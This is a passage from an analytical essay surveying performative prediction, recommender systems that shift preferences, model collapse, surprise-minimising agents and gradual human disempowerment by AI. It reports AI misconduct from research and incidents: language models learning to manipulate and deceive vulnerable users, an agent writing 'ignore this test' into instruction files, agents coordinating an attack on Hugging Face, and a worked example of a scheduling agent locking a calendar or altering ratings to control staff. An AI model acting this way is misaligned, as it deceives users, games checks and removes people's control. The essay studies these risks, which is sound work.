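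Retraining can fail to settle on a stable model if the world responds too sharply to its predictions. Suppose people crowd onto a beach whenever a website puts the chance of a crowd below one half, and stay away otherwise. The website forecasts 0 and the beach fills up, so it forecasts 1 and the beach empties, and the forecasts keep alternating. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that a stable model need not exist. The optimal forecast is one half, although the beach is then empty every time.

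They also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the world's response is weak, with a bound on the distance that grows in proportion to ε. In the concert example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance, from 0.6 to 1, is 0.4. Both are large on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem guarantees little about systems with strong influence.

Recent work extends these results to harder conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms that learn continuously reach stability under any distribution map, as long as their average loss in the long run is no higher than that of the best fixed model. No single forecast is stable for the beach, so stability in that case has to mean something broader, such as a mixture of forecasts. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study worlds that change partly because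 of the model and partly for other reasons.

Hardt considers systems whose influence on what they predict is too strong to meet the original condition. Suppose the time people spend watching a video is 0.3 hours because of its quality, plus 1.5 times whatever the platform predicted, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Retraining from a prediction of 0 gives 0.3, then 0.75, then 1.425, and the predictions keep growing without limit. If the developers add a penalty on large predictions, with a weight of 1, each new prediction is half what it would otherwise have been, and the predictions settle at 0.6. People then watch for 1.2 hours, twice the prediction. Hardt argues that the predictions still rank the videos in order of quality, even if quality affects watch time much less than promotion does.

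That conclusion holds only if promotion affects all the videos equally. Suppose one video has a quality of 0.2 and an influence of 0.8, and another has a quality of 0.4 and an influence of 0.2. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1.0 and 0.5, so the lower-quality video ranks higher. Hardt's formula for unequal influence accounts for this.

Hardt also shows how to measure a system's influence from three successive models. The concert forecast rose by 0.3 and then by 0.15, and the ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.5, is the strength of the forecast's influence. Subtracting that influence leaves 0.3, the share of concerts that would sell out if the website announced a forecast of 0. The method fails if the club books more popular bands between rounds, because it can't separate the bands' effect from the forecast's.

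A website that always announced 1 couldn't do this calculation. All its data would come from concerts it had announced as certain, so it couldn't tell how many people came for the music. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A system that rebuilds its surroundings loses information about what they were like before.

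### What leads a learner to use its influence

Ordinary training would leave the concert forecast at 0.6, because it treats the recorded concerts as fixed and 0.6 has the lowest loss on them. Finding out that 0.7 does better requires announcing 0.7, waiting for new concerts and comparing the losses, which are 0.23 for 0.7 and 0.24 for 0.6.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find out which training procedures make this comparison when their designers don't intend it. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. They call the incentive for a behaviour hidden if the behaviour would improve the learner's score but the learner acts as if it wouldn't.

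In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the accurate prediction for each is zero. If its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step. With a variance of 1, predicting 0.51 adds about 0.26 to the expected squared error now but removes 1 from it at the next step.

The other test uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to high reward. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 immediately and lowers its reward by 1 at the next step, so always defecting averages −0.5, while always cooperating averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

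Standard learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains a group of learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still short-sighted and the performance measure was unchanged, but learners that happened to cooperate got higher rewards over time, so the selection step copied them. Failures were more common with larger groups and more frequent selection.

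The same failures also occurred without selection. They appeared when another outer algorithm adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over several steps, but not when it adjusted them to increase reward over a single step. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs with no outer algorithm, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The Q-learner usually repeated its last move, so in its records cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which pays 0, and defection mostly followed defection, which pays −0.5. It therefore overestimated the immediate value of cooperating.

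Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This reduced failures to nearly the normal level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Swapping removes only the rewards that arrive later, so it wouldn't help with the concert forecast, where the announcement affects the same concert used to score the website.

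They then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to a type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if the article interested them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Context swapping didn't work here. Because the modellers built in the users' reactions, the simulation shows that a change in the training method can increase such effects, but not how large they are on real platforms.

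A company that tests several versions of its recommender and keeps the one that gets the most clicks carries out a similar selection. This selection can reward influence over users even if each version was trained only to predict the next click. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the related point that firms can use predictive models to steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for the firm.

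### Recommenders that change what people like

A recommender can also plan how it influences users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The simulated users' preferences drifted towards whatever the users expected the recommender to show them. Users with particular preferences also chose more consistently, which made them easier to keep engaged.

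A system that completely replaced someone's preferences could still score well on engagement. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored the chosen items by the preferences that users started with, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random.

| Total value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with a penalty |
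|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. The items users chose had no value by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' preferences, but by less, so removing the incentive to change people doesn't remove the effect.

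The penalised recommender does best in the lower two rows partly because Carroll and colleagues trained it on those measures. Its loss of engagement is more informative. They describe the loss as slight, but 5.28 is 30% below 7.49, and a company might not accept that. The method also worked when they replaced the true model of the users with one learned from records of users' choices, and a real platform would have only such records. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded and that real users' preferences change in more complicated ways.

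Using initial or natural preferences as a standard partly avoids the problem that people get used to what they are given. It doesn't settle which changes are good, though, since by that standard a reader who came to love opera through a recommender would have been led astray. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a departure from these standards as a reason to investigate.

Language models can learn to influence the people who rate them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved appropriately with the rest. A developer who checked only average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

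Sometimes a system's designers, rather than the system itself, change what it is predicting. Developers often train systems on people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours, and the training assumes a particular model of how people compare them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes interfaces that bring people's answers closer to the assumed model while aiming to leave their underlying preferences unchanged. If the preferences do stay the same, the system learns them more accurately, but if they change, the answers fit the model better without being a better guide to what people want.

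*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. People engaged more with the platform during the campaign, and the recommender learned from their behaviour and reallocated their feeds, so the higher engagement outlasted the campaign. The study supports this explanation with changes in the categories of content shown and differences between users, which a novelty effect would not easily explain. The experiment shows that a recommender can make a temporary change in people's behaviour persist, but not that the recommender was optimising to change them.

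*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model and its users' preferences change together. The model generates several items, users pick the ones they like best, and developers train the next model on those picks. Meanwhile, users' preferences drift towards what the model produces.

Suppose 60% of a platform's pictures are landscapes and 40% are portraits, and users start with no preference. They choose between two random pictures each time, and in each round their preference moves halfway towards the mix on show. With the sharpness of choice in Wei and colleagues' formula set to 1, landscapes make up 79% of the pictures after five rounds and more than 99% after ten. Users now prefer landscapes and the model supplies them, only because landscapes started ahead.

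Wei and colleagues prove that any item with a large enough head start wins in this way, provided that no other item shares its features. They also prove that mixing in enough real data at each round leads the system to the same end state from any starting point. If half the training data in the example came from a fixed collection with equal numbers of landscapes and portraits, landscapes would fall to about 51% after ten rounds. In the general proof, the bound on how much one round can magnify a difference between two models is about 139 at the same sharpness, which guarantees a single end state only when less than about 0.7% of the training data is synthetic. Wei and colleagues report that experiments with image generators and a small language model agree with their theory.

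### Training on text that earlier models wrote

People post language models' text online, where others read it and developers may collect it to train later models. This text meets the criterion for niche construction because it lasts, other people encounter it, and it changes the process that produces a later model's data.

Shumailov and others showed in 2024 that training language models on their own output can lead to model collapse, in which their text grows less varied until it no longer resembles the original data. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a paper about models that retrieve documents they wrote themselves, explains the cause with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then reweight it to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again.

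This is likely to happen quickly. There is a 73% chance that ten rolls will miss at least one of the six faces, and a face that has disappeared can't return, because every later die is based on rolls of an earlier one. Each disappearance also makes the rolls easier to predict. The model therefore fits its data better as it becomes less like the original die, although nothing in its training rewards it for simplifying the data.

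A model's own text is also unusually easy for it to predict. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned small language model was much more confident about text it had generated than about text it hadn't seen. Common methods of generating text also favour the most probable wording, so even a perfect model would produce too much typical text. In self-evidencing terms, a web full of a model's output would be strong evidence for that model without showing that it accurately predicts what people write.

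How serious this is depends on what else goes into the training data. Hardt analyses an idealised case with unlimited data and perfect training, where a model trained only on its own output doesn't change. Collapse therefore comes from limited samples and imperfect training. If a constant share of each round's data is fresh real data and the rest comes from the latest model, the model approaches the real distribution. With 10% real data, the gap shrinks by a tenth each round and falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

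In this analysis, progress would be much slower if developers kept all the old data when they added new data. If the original collection is as large as one round's additions and 10% of each round is real, reducing the gap to a tenth of its size would take more than ten billion rounds, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. The slowdown matters only if the first model was inaccurate. Keeping a good original collection does no harm in Hardt's model, and Hardt notes earlier findings that accumulated real data can stabilise training.

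*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Schaeffer and others, who argue that the most severe collapse results depend on strong assumptions and that realistic training may weaken the effect. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study a learner whose own past output reappears among its examples. They show that remedies developers already use, such as cleaning data, watermarking text and filtering output, can work in theory but fail in some cases. Collapse is therefore a risk when models train on model-written text without enough real data, but these studies do not show that it is inevitable.

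### Rewarding an agent for familiar surroundings

None of these systems had predictability as its stated goal. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, made it the goal. Their method, whose name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", draws on the free energy principle and rewards an agent for being in states like those it has already been in. In each episode, the program does the following:

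1. It starts with a record containing only the agent's initial state.
2. The agent acts, and the world moves to a new state.
3. The program rewards the agent with ln p(s), which is minus the surprisal of the new state s under a model fitted to the record.
4. It adds the new state to the record and refits the model.
5. After several episodes, it adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward.

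If an agent has been upright for eight of ten steps and on the ground for two, a simple count-based model assigns a reward of −0.22 to being upright and −1.61 to being on the ground. The policy also takes the current model as an input, so the agent can learn to accept an unfamiliar state now if that makes its record more predictable later.

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in games and simulated robotics, with no reward for the task. In Tetris, the agent learned to clear rows, because new patterns keep appearing as the board fills. After 3,000 rounds of training it played almost perfectly, without losing a game, and matched an agent rewarded for not losing. In two shooting games based on Doom, it learned to avoid fireballs. Simulated humanoids learned to steady themselves at the edge of a cliff, to stay on a pedestal while objects hit them, and to jump forward on a treadmill moving backwards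 at 1 metre per second. Agents rewarded for novelty did worse, filling the Tetris board with new patterns and making the humanoids fall in a greater variety of ways.

The reward has no term for winning or standing up. A humanoid on a flat floor could probably get a high reward by lying still, so the cliff and the pedestal help make balancing the predictable choice. As in the maze where walking made paths, the behaviour is useful partly because of the world the modellers chose.

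Berseth and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by comparing the entropy of the states that agents visited with the entropy under random play. A large negative difference for SMiRL means that the agent had a lot of disorder to reduce.

| Game | SMiRL compared with random play | Novelty-seeking compared with random play |
|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 |
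| TakeCover (Doom) | −7.3 | −1.2 |
| Space Invaders | −10.2 | 1.9 |
| River Raid | 5.8 | −5.5 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | 17.2 |

In Berzerk, random play already keeps the agent within a narrow range of states, so SMiRL has little to improve. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason. In River Raid, it visited a wider range of states than random play did. A static world raises the dark-room problem again, because the agent can get a high reward by doing nothing.

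SMiRL also explores poorly. In one task, enemies chase the agent through a house, and it can reach a safe room only through doors that change position between episodes. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to accept more surprise early on to reach safety. On the treadmill, SMiRL needed a similar bonus to develop a good walk. The results depend on what the agent observes, since it will ignore disorder that its observations leave out.

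The record can also contain states that the agent has never visited. Berseth and colleagues started the record with a picture of a Tetris board showing a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture. This is their paper's clearest demonstration of how an expectation supplied by the experimenters can act as a goal.

Later work has mostly used the method alongside other rewards. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it to a reward for managing energy use in a simulation, and found that a small weight of 0.12 worked best and made energy use more consistent. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues built an agent that switches between seeking and avoiding surprise, because neither works in every environment.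 The agent chooses between them according to how well it can control the entropy around it.

Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a cartoon of a robot that builds a shelter against the weather. The shelter is unfamiliar at first, but the robot's observations then vary less inside it than they would outside. No agent in their experiments had anything to build with. Tetris comes closest, since each cleared row changes the board on which the next blocks land, but the board and the agent's record of it disappear when the game ends.

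## AI agents that could rebuild their surroundings

Unlike the agents in the SMiRL experiments, today's software agents have something to build with, because they can edit code, write files, send messages and publish web pages that people and other programs go on using. If they also reduced surprise as active inference claims organisms do, they might start to reshape the people around them. The worry runs as follows:

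1. A capable agent acts to reduce the surprise it expects.
2. A world that the agent controls is less surprising than one it doesn't.
3. People are part of the agent's world.
4. So the agent has a reason to make people more predictable.

An agent could predict people better by learning more about them, limiting what they can do, or changing what they want. The argument doesn't establish which of these the agent would choose.

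### Whether AI systems try to avoid surprise

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Training reduces the average surprisal of the actual next tokens. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models therefore fit active inference in most respects, with training in the place of perception. Pezzulo and others had distinguished living things from generative AI more sharply. They held that living things learn their models through purposeful contact with the world, and that this gives them a sense that things matter, which generative AI lacks.

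Kulveit and colleagues reply that language models do act, because their text has effects. Users carry out plans a chatbot has written, other software runs its output, and some of its text ends up on web pages. In their view, models in 2023 mainly lacked a fast way to perceive the effects of their output. They expected developers to close this gap by training models on pages that earlier models wrote, fine-tuning them on conversations with users, or letting them learn continuously from each exchange. They predicted that models would then develop a drive to change the world, "driven purely by the prediction error minimization objective".

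Coding agents, which are language models that can run programs, have since closed part of the gap. A coding agent changes a file, runs a test and reads the result, so it perceives the effects of its actions within a session, although its underlying model usually stays the same.

But training a model on data that its predecessor helped produce doesn't by itself create a drive to change the world. Suppose users respond to a chatbot's ordinary replies in ten equally likely ways, so each response has a surprisal of 2.30 nats. If the chatbot ends with "Shall I go on?", users become much easier to predict, because nine in ten say yes, and a yes has a surprisal of only 0.11 nats. Suppose also that 30% of the recorded replies end with this question, and developers train the next model on those records. The model learns to ask the question 30% of the time, because training rewards it for reproducing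 the records, not for making future users predictable.

The habit would grow if the developers tried several versions of the chatbot and kept the one that best predicted its own users. Krueger and colleagues found the same effect when they added a selection step to their learners. The drive that Kulveit and colleagues predict is therefore possible, but it depends both on how developers choose between models and on whether a model's output returns to its training data.

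Many language models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) treats a Bayesian version of reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and hardly any preference among the others. On this reading, a failed test would be surprising for an agent that earns reward when its code passes tests. A user's change of mind would matter to the agent only if it made the tests harder to pass. The premise that capable agents reduce surprise is then true, but it means little more than that they seek reward.

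Reward can still give an agent a reason to influence people. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out that training on human feedback rewards a model for how its output affects the people judging it. They think this favours output that steers the world over output that simply answers the question. Williams and Carroll's manipulative models are an example. But such a model would aim for approval, and people who approve of it may still be unpredictable in other ways.

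The premise fits best where developers build an agent on active inference from the start, so that it has explicit preferences and chooses actions by expected free energy. Friston and colleagues, writing for the AI company VERSES, define intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a model of one's sensed world. They add that, heuristically, "maximizing model evidence means making the world as predictable as possible". They have cooperation in mind, in which people and machines can predict each other because they have come to share a model.

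Some designs also let the agent's experience shape its preferences. In *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026), a physical agent prefers to protect humans and avoid crashes, but it also prefers situations that experience has made familiar. A delivery robot that had mostly worked on empty pavements would then come to prefer them empty, the same problem that led the simulated agents to seek out obstacles.

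*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) warns that describing systems as if they literally maximised evidence risks mistaking the model for the system it describes. The warning matters most for systems that nobody designed to maximise evidence. As with the beavers, calling a language model self-evidencing predicts nothing about its behaviour until someone has estimated its preferences independently of the behaviour to be explained.

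### When control lowers expected free energy

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026), which connects active inference with AI safety, describes an agent that seeks states where each of its actions has a predictable result. Whether such an agent would control people depends on the rest of its model.

Suppose a program schedules meetings for an office, and staff can move any meeting that doesn't suit them. Six in ten meetings stay where the program put them if it has no information about the staff, and nine in ten stay if it learns their habits. The program could also lock the calendar so that nobody can move a meeting. This would be niche construction, because the lock lasts and changes what everyone in the office encounters.

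The table gives the expected free energy of each option in nats, where lower is better. In the first three rows, the program's model treats the moves as random. In the last two, it treats each move as having a cause the program can discover, such as a dentist's appointment.

| The program's model | Propose without knowing habits | Propose from learned habits | Lock the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
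| Prefers meetings to stay put (0.9); moves are random | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| No preference about moves; moves are random | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Prefers meetings to stay put and staff to rate the times well (0.9 each); moves are random | 1.97 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| Prefers meetings to stay put (0.9); moves have causes | 0.31 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Prefers meetings to stay put (0.99); moves have causes | 1.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

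The top row is the case the worry describes. Learning about the staff helps the program, but locking the calendar helps it more.

Without a preference about moves, the program gains nothing from control. A locked calendar is perfectly predictable, yet it scores the same as the others, because expected free energy counts predictability only in relation to preferred outcomes. A controlled world is still less surprising in the everyday sense, but that gives this agent no reason to act. It would give a reason to a SMiRL agent, which is rewarded for predictability itself.

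A preference for good ratings makes learning the best option. The third row assumes that staff would give good ratings to only three in ten locked meetings, and it adds the scores for moves and for ratings. But this protection fails if the program can change the ratings. If it could persuade staff to like fixed times, so that they gave good ratings to nine in ten locked meetings, the lock would score 0.43 and be the best option again. Deleting the bad ratings would also work, but that is sensor tampering, a separate problem.

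Curiosity explains the fourth row. If a meeting moves because someone has an appointment, the program learns about the appointment by seeing the move, and that information improves its expected free energy score. In the earlier example, the tenant's curiosity about a new room ran out after one visit, but staff have new appointments every week, so the program always has more to learn. Its curiosity is not concern for their welfare, because it would get the same score whether people moved meetings for a holiday or a funeral.

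In the last row, a more precise preference outweighs curiosity. If a program prefers that 99 in 100 meetings stay put, a calendar in which people move one in ten is too far from what it prefers. Friston and colleagues say that some preferences should be precise, such as not being eaten, and others loose, such as having coffee rather than tea. A program whose preference about meetings was as precise as an animal's preference for not being eaten would lock the calendar.

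These results assume that people accept the lock, but staff might arrange their own meetings by phone. Suppose the program also preferred its meetings to take place, with a preferred probability of 0.9. If only half of the locked meetings took place, the lock's score in the top row would rise from 0.11 to 1.31. Learned habits would score 0.65 if nine in ten of those meetings took place. Controlling people can therefore make them less predictable, but this deters an agent only if the agent foresees it. The maze agent could not have foreseen it, because its model did not include its own effects on its surroundings.

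Kulveit and colleagues expect tighter feedback to help models learn about their own effects. They compare a model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and finds herself on the screens by waving a hand. Knowing its own effects would help an agent avoid harmful changes, but also plan a lock-in that people would be unlikely to resist.

### What agents already change

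*Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes language agents that already interact with people, financial systems and online communities, in environments that no researcher controls and that depend partly on their own history. By the earlier criterion, an agent's changes to these environments count as niche construction only if they last and others encounter them.

Agents' private notes are a borderline case of niche construction. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares four versions of a coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Some versions must keep their current hypothesis about the game in a file, as a program they can run and test. The file changes what the agent can predict but does not change the game, so it works more like memory than a dam. If a different agent later opened the file,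 it would be part of that agent's surroundings, just as the oil on the anvil is for a young monkey.

Instruction files are a clearer case. These are text files in a software project that coding agents read when they start work, and they explain, for example, how to run the project's tests. People write many of them, but agents can write or edit them too. If an agent wrongly concludes that a failing test is broken and adds the line "ignore this test", later agents will follow the line and leave the fault unfixed. The test will then keep failing, which will seem to confirm the note. This is niche construction because the change lasts and others encounter it, but it harms the project.

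According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they are merged. These are the company's own figures, but they leave little doubt that Claude works in an environment that it largely built.

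*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws the same conclusion and calls such agents niche constructors, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates new possibilities for its own later work when it changes a code base. This fits the biologists' definition. It is also self-evidencing if the changes make the code more like what Claude expects, but there is little evidence that they do. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but Anthropic also released better models during that time. A fairer test would give one model equally difficult tasks in code that it wrote and in code that people wrote. Better results in its own code would show that the model fits the niche it built.

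Even then, people would deserve much of the credit. Anthropic's engineers direct and review the work, and Anthropic reports that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them. The code base therefore mostly fulfils the engineers' preferences. The influence of Claude's own expectations would be easier to see in choices the engineers leave open, such as how to name things or divide up files. If an automated reviewer also favoured familiar-looking code, those habits would spread without anyone choosing them.

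Models also shape the text that later models train on. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that those later models may come to accurately represent a world that earlier models partly made.

Agents can also build things for one another without permission. For example, agents in a July 2026 test at OpenAI used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

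### What people build for machines

An environment may suit an agent because people, rather than the agent, adapted it. A shop may publish a plain version of its web pages so that shopping agents can read the prices, and a warehouse may paint lines on the floor for its robots to follow. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this enveloping. People match the surroundings to the machine's abilities, and the machine may have no preferences.

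Enveloping can make a machine seem more capable than it is. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, point out that a robot may be highly autonomous on an orderly factory floor but not in a chaotic public space. People now envelop language agents too. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys how researchers model, construct and evaluate environments for these agents, and treats this work as a subject in its own right alongside agent design.

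How to prevent a bad change depends on who makes it. If the shop's plain pages left out the safety warnings, someone would have to persuade or require the shop to include them, and changing the shopping agent's preferences would not help. The two cases can overlap when the shop asks a coding agent to write the pages, because the agent builds them but the shop decides what to build and why.

People can also envelop themselves by adapting their behavior to what a machine can handle. Callers learn to use short, stock phrases with an automated phone system because it doesn't understand anything else. This makes them more predictable, which is the effect people worry AI agents will have, but the phone system has no goal of making them so. The company uses the system to save money, and callers adapt to get through.

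### Losing influence without a controlling agent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future through many changes of this kind. Jan Kulveit also co-wrote *Predictive Minds*, but this argument needs neither a surprise-reducing agent nor any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. It concerns economies, cultures and states, and it has these steps:

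1. Large social systems serve human preferences fairly well, though not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
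5. The systems affect one another, so economic power can buy political influence, which brings more economic power.
6. People could eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might struggle even to meet their basic needs.

The economy shows how the need for human work protects people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. People have money to spend mostly because others need their work. If firms paid for AI instead, less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want. Firms that kept people in charge might lose to competitors that didn't. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make workers even easier to replace.

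Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live well on investments or state payments while the economy increasingly serves ends other than theirs. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even as the economy grows.

In niche construction terms, people have built institutions that depend on human work, and later generations inherit both the institutions and the protection this dependence gives. Replacing human work can remove the protection while leaving the institutions in place, so their outward stability could hide the change. Competition between firms is enough to explain the replacement, so predictability adds little to the explanation. Similarly, no animal in the pasture had to aim at overgrazing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling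 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and suggests that much of the remedy will lie in how societies adopt AI and look after people's needs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out how societies react. He finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh model only feedback that makes the risks worse. He argues that people interpret new technology, disagree about it, organise and resist, and that the outcome depends on what they do. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to go through. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so no single path describes them all.

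His point about interpretation resembles performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. If people believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction of disempowerment could instead make itself false, like the forecast of a traffic jam that keeps drivers at home. If enough people believed the prediction, they might pass laws that prevented disempowerment.

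Jedlička is right that opposition belongs in the model, but he overstates how far the scenario ignores it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and voting, and argue that AI would weaken them. If dockers do 90% of the work at a port, a strike stops almost everything. If machines take over all but 10% of the work, the same strike barely slows the port. The dockers would still have their votes, however, and could press for a law to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

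The dispute is therefore about timing, because people would have to organise while their work and votes still gave them influence. Neither side estimates how long that influence would last. Jedlička treats his historical cases as heuristic and doesn't claim that AI will follow them. The cases show that societies have changed the course of technologies before, but in each one the economy still needed human labour.

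Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose influence even if each AI system were aligned with its developers' intentions. A port's machines, for example, could do exactly what the port's owners want, and the dockers would still lose their influence. Better design can address the narrower worry about an agent that reshapes the people it works with.

### Designs that would leave people as they are

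A safe design would have to ensure that the calendar program keeps learning from the staff when they surprise it and gains nothing by making them unable to surprise it.

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose agents that infer other agents' models of the world, including their preferences, and act to fulfil them. They use active inference throughout and define the well-being of an agent at a given time as

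well-being = log P(d)

where P(d) is the probability that the agent's own model gives to its data, so that harm is its surprisal. In their main example, an artificial agent prefers people to have low harm and is uncertain how well they are doing. Expected free energy then gives it a reason to ask. They hope that such an agent would also learn to obey orders, since disobedience surprises people.

Under this definition, a robot can raise a person's measured well-being more by changing her expectations than by meeting them. Suppose a robot looks after a woman who expects an afternoon walk with a probability of 0.8 but gets one only every other day. Her average surprisal is 0.92 nats. If the robot arranges a walk on eight days in ten, her average surprisal falls to 0.50. If the robot instead teaches her to expect to stay indoors with a probability of 0.99, and then keeps her indoors, her average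 surprisal falls to 0.01.

The robot would not gain from this if its designers scored every day by the expectations the woman had before it arrived. Staying indoors would then have a surprisal of 1.61 nats, and the walks would score better. Carroll and colleagues used the same method when they judged recommenders by users' initial preferences. It has the same drawback here, because it would count a change of mind as harm even if she was glad of it. The designers could let her approve changes to the standard, but they would have to make sure the robot couldn't talk her into approving them.

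Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge several of these dangers. They write that an agent might use a good model of people to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent one might deceive people for their own good, or override explicit orders if it inferred that people would be better off. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough. They also point out that fitting a person's expectations doesn't make something helpful, since a rock at rest fits them too. The proposal is a research plan, since nobody has yet built agents that can learn the structure of another agent's model in this way.

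Friston and colleagues want people and AI systems to share a model, and they think an AI that asks people questions would be closer to genuine intelligence. But a shared model could result from either side adjusting to the other. If the office program never revised its predictions about meeting times, the staff might eventually accept them, and the two sides would then predict each other perfectly. Friston and colleagues warn against losing a healthy diversity of perspectives and call for safeguards against abuses of power. In their scheme, diversity makes the whole system better informed, which is a reason to preserve people's differences as long as the system can use them.

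Wilson and colleagues argue that external controls lose effect as agents explore more to resolve ambiguity, so governance has to shift to adjusting the agents' prior preferences. In an active inference agent, an inspector can read the beliefs and preferences that led to an action. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated T-shaped maze that contains cheese, an electric shock and a cue, and compare agents by their empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it will observe.

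Empowerment could also be measured for people. An employee who can reliably either keep a meeting or move it has an empowerment of 0.69 nats over that meeting. Locking the calendar reduces it to zero. A program that strongly preferred staff to keep this empowerment would have a reason to leave the calendar open even if nobody used the option. It would protect the staff's ability to choose without having to guess what they would choose. It is hard to decide which abilities to count, though, since people also want some things fixed, such as the date of payday.

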